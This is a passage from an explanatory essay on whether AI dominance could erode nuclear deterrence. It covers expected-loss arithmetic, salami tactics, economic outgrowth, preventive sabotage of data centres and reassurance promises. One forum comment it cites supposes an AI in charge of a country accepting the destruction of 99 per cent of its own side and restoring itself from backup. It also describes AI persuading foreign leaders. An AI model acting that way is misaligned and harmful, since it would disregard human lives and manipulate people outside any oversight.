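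The model shows why wealth alone might not raise the ceiling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation would cost the AI-dominant state 1,000 units (*L*), and that it is considering two demands:

| Demand | Gain (*G*) | Chance of a launch (*r*) | Expected loss if *s* is 0.9 | Expected loss if *s* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as an end to one series of missile tests | 5 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
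| Vital, such as a new government | 100 | 50% | 450 | 100 |

The small demand is worth making even if the warheads have a 90 per cent chance of surviving and reaching their targets, but the vital one is worth making only if that chance is below 20 per cent. Cutting *s* from 0.9 to 0.3 would be a great technical achievement, but the vital demand would still carry an expected loss of 150 units for a gain of 100.

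Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They expect a state with a commanding AI lead to win proxy wars and distant disputes but not to invade a country whose nuclear weapons still work. By the same reasoning, they argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still protect its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

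The historical evidence that surviving warheads limit a stronger state's demands is weaker than the North Korean example suggests, because artillery and Chinese support also protect North Korea. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. But neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so these defeats show that occupying a hostile country is hard even when it has no warheads. AI might make occupation easier, for example by replacing soldiers with drones. Warheads would then have to deter invasions that the difficulty of occupation deters now.

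Some demands are hard to classify as small or vital. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks the winner's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Once American victory was clear, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they accepted limits on AI, it would promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the technology's peaceful benefits. Accepting would seem a small concession for a weak state with hardly any AI of its own, unless it needed AI to keep its launchers hidden. In that case the deal would lower *s* year after year, and a government that foresaw this would treat the demand as vital.

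### Four ways to raise the ceiling

The vital demand becomes worth making if any one of the four quantities changes enough:

| Quantity | How an AI-dominant state might change it | Value at which the vital demand pays, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Better tracking and missile defence | Below 0.2 |
| *r* | Gradual pressure, or persuasion of the other side's leaders | Below about 11% |
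| *L* | Industry that survives an attack or recovers quickly | Below about 220 |
| *G* | A bigger prize, or a cheaper conventional war | Above 450 |

Smaller changes can also matter in combination. If *s* fell to 0.5, *r* to 30 per cent or *L* to 500, the expected loss would stay above 200 units in each case. If all three happened together, it would be 75, and the AI-dominant state would gain by making the vital demand. A defender who checks only whether the launchers are safe could miss this combined effect.

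*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, argues that this limit on what the dominant state could demand would not last. Its author doubts that even a large technological lead would make a leader confident enough to launch a disarming strike out of the blue, so the argument relies largely on slower methods.

### Pressure and persuasion

In one of the post's scenarios, the leading state builds overwhelming conventional forces and then asks for one concession at a time. AI would make these salami tactics more effective, because untraceable automated attacks might slow the rival's industry and military research, and propaganda could convince its elite that resistance was hopeless. In the post's example, the United States pushes for Taiwan's independence by persuading influential Chinese people that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat.

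The author concedes that nobody can reliably predict which demand will bring a nuclear response. One leader may tolerate a great deal of harm, while another reacts violently to a minor insult. The dominant state's AI would therefore have to predict the leader's decisions very well or manipulate them. The author expects AI to persuade an ordinary person who has no help, but not leaders whose own AI advisers can check its arguments. A weak state might have no adviser it could trust, especially if the dominant state had built the model. But the AI's messages would also have to reach their audience, and few foreign messages reach the people around Kim Jong Un.

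Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyber operations to coerce nuclear states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Small uses of force have often gone unpunished, as with India's air strikes and the reported American commando landing in North Korea, but they achieved little. Pakistan did not promise to abandon the militants, and North Korea kept improving its missiles despite American sabotage. An AI-dominant state could apply such pressure more often and more skilfully, so it might get better results. But there is no example on record of small pressures together forcing a nuclear state to disarm.

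### Outgrowing a nuclear state

An AI-dominant state might not need to threaten anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anybody. At present most economies grow by a roughly steady percentage, so a country eight times as large as another tends to stay eight times as large. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it grew. In Davidson's simplest version, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* has, after time *t*, a size of

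*Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *k* is a constant. A larger economy speeds up sooner. If two countries start at 15 to 1, like the United States and Russia, the ratio is 29 to 1 when the leader has doubled in size, 141 to 1 when it has grown tenfold and about 1,400 to 1 when it has grown a hundredfold. By then the smaller economy has grown by only 7 per cent.

This version leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because American companies would want to sell their AI abroad and the factories using it would be in other countries. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow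 the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, which would be too slow if the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace. Copying would help North Korea less than most countries, because sanctions already cut it off from much trade.

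A nuclear state might keep its weapons even if its economy became tiny relative to its rival's. If the American economy were 1,400 times the size of Russia's, Russia would be only somewhat worse off relative to the United States than North Korea is today, at about 900 to 1. North Korea still has its government and its weapons, although it has needed Chinese trade to keep them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that such dependence makes small nuclear powers easier to control, and mentions China's hold over North Korea's coal and food. But North Korea still tested nuclear weapons over China's objections.

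The post's best example is the Soviet Union, which fell apart in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads after a long and costly arms race. Nuclear threats are useless against economic decline because there is no attack to retaliate against. But the United States did not gain control of Russia, which took over the Soviet arsenal, and still would not fight it directly when it invaded Ukraine three decades later. The Soviet collapse is evidence that a nuclear state can lose most of its influence without a war, and that its successor can still limit what others demand.

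Rapid growth could also make a weak state safer by reducing what anyone would gain from conquering it. A country a thousand times richer than its neighbour would gain little from seizing the neighbour's factories or workers. It might instead take things that no weak state would launch a nuclear weapon to protect. Davidson's example is resources in space, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

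### A dominant state that fears damage less

A comment on the forum post suggests that an AI in charge of a country with automated, widely scattered factories and data centres might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side as long as the enemy was completely destroyed. The country could lose most of these sites and rebuild from the rest, and it could restore any destroyed AI from a backup.

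The post's author agrees that this would matter for an AI in charge, but thinks a government that cares about its people would remain easy to threaten. In this view, a democratic United States would not attack China with new weapons unless it was almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response. The example with *L* at 1,000 supports this, because *L* would have to fall by about 78 per cent for the vital demand to be worth making while *s* is 0.9. Spare industry could not reduce *L* that far if deaths made up even a quarter of the loss that leaders feared. McNamara's assured-destruction standard counted both industry and population, and automation would protect only the industry.

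The author worries more that leaders who no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers will take greater risks with those citizens' lives. This would probably lead to harder bargaining in crises rather than deliberate nuclear war. Powell's measure of resolve gives a rough idea of the effect's size. In the earlier example, a state trying to overthrow a weaker government would accept an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If automation halved the loss it feared, it would accept 20 per cent.

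In the short term, AI could give a weak state better targets. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground could take three to five times as long. They recommend putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this could also make a threat to attack them easier to believe. A weak state might then be able to threaten something its opponent valued highly without threatening millions of lives, though it would still need missiles that could reach the data centres.

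### What a weak state could do with the time

The forum post concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time. A state that keeps its opponent unsure can use the delay to hide its forces better and develop its own AI, which prolongs the uncertainty. China could probably do this until new technology began arriving more slowly. Russia has large and varied forces but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would weaken unless a country such as China gave it chips and advanced models. The post ranks the small nuclear powers as the easiest to disempower because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and most depend more on other countries.

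This ranking treats very different states as one group. France and Britain are American allies, and India depends far less on outsiders than North Korea does. The claim fits North Korea and Pakistan best. Even for them, time has some value without advanced AI, because soldiers can keep digging tunnels and building decoys.

How long the weapons protect the weak state depends on how fast *s* falls. If *s* started at 0.9 and fell by a quarter each year, the opponent would begin to gain from making the vital demand after six years. If a patron's help halved the rate of decline, this would happen after twelve years. The weak state would benefit permanently only if its opponent's progress slowed, its own defences caught up or the opponent's government lost interest in the demand.

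A weak state that uses a patron's AI to plan the movements of its missile launchers must give the software their locations. If the patron could read that data or switch the software off, it would gain great power over the weak state. A government might accept this from China to avoid worse treatment by the United States, but it would still depend on a stronger power.

The weak state could also lower its nuclear threshold, as Pakistan has tried to do. In the example, raising the chance of a launch over a small demand from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent would be enough to make that demand not worth making. But a state that ran that risk over each of 50 small demands would have about a 26 per cent chance of ending up in a nuclear war, which is a very high risk to take over demands such as stopping some missile tests.

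Goldstein and Salib mention a more extreme threat. A weak state could hide a stockpile of warheads in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to detonate them there, which might cause a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop that. But forecasts of nuclear winter depend mostly on smoke from burning cities, so 60 warheads exploding in an empty valley would be a much smaller danger to the rest of the world.

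### Would a rival risk nuclear war to stop an AI lead?

A government that expects its warheads to become useless might act while they still work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field). TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* extends the point to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first and so has a reason to stop others.

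Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give one state a monopoly on power, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases.

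Others doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point in an AI project at which a government would know it had to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing for advanced AI and deterring such a race through sabotage would both increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

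Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to expect restraint. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country fighting a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, similarly argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the superpowers had years to learn to live with each other's nuclear weapons, whereas an AI lead could change the balance within weeks or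 months.

The history of preventive attacks is an imperfect guide, because the states that considered them were usually stronger than their targets. Israel could bomb an Iraqi reactor without fearing for its own existence. A weak state that attacked American data centres would risk destruction. Suppose it thought that such an attack carried a 60 per cent chance of ruin but, if it survived, would halve the risk of American AI being used to overthrow it. It should attack only if it thought that risk was otherwise above 75 per cent. Sabotage by hackers would be much safer, and North Korea already has skilled hackers.

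Few governments are likely to be that certain of disaster. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an adversary may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The adversary may also expect to catch up later. They argue that modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a desperate attack. For example, American leaders could make public promises, or developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern their AI systems. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests an AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other nations.

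Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt such promises. The United States could gain far more from breaking a promise once it had overwhelming power, and the leaders who made the promise could change their minds or leave office. Gaddafi's overthrow and the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran give weak states recent reasons to worry about both. Such a government would probably keep its warheads even if it believed the current American president.
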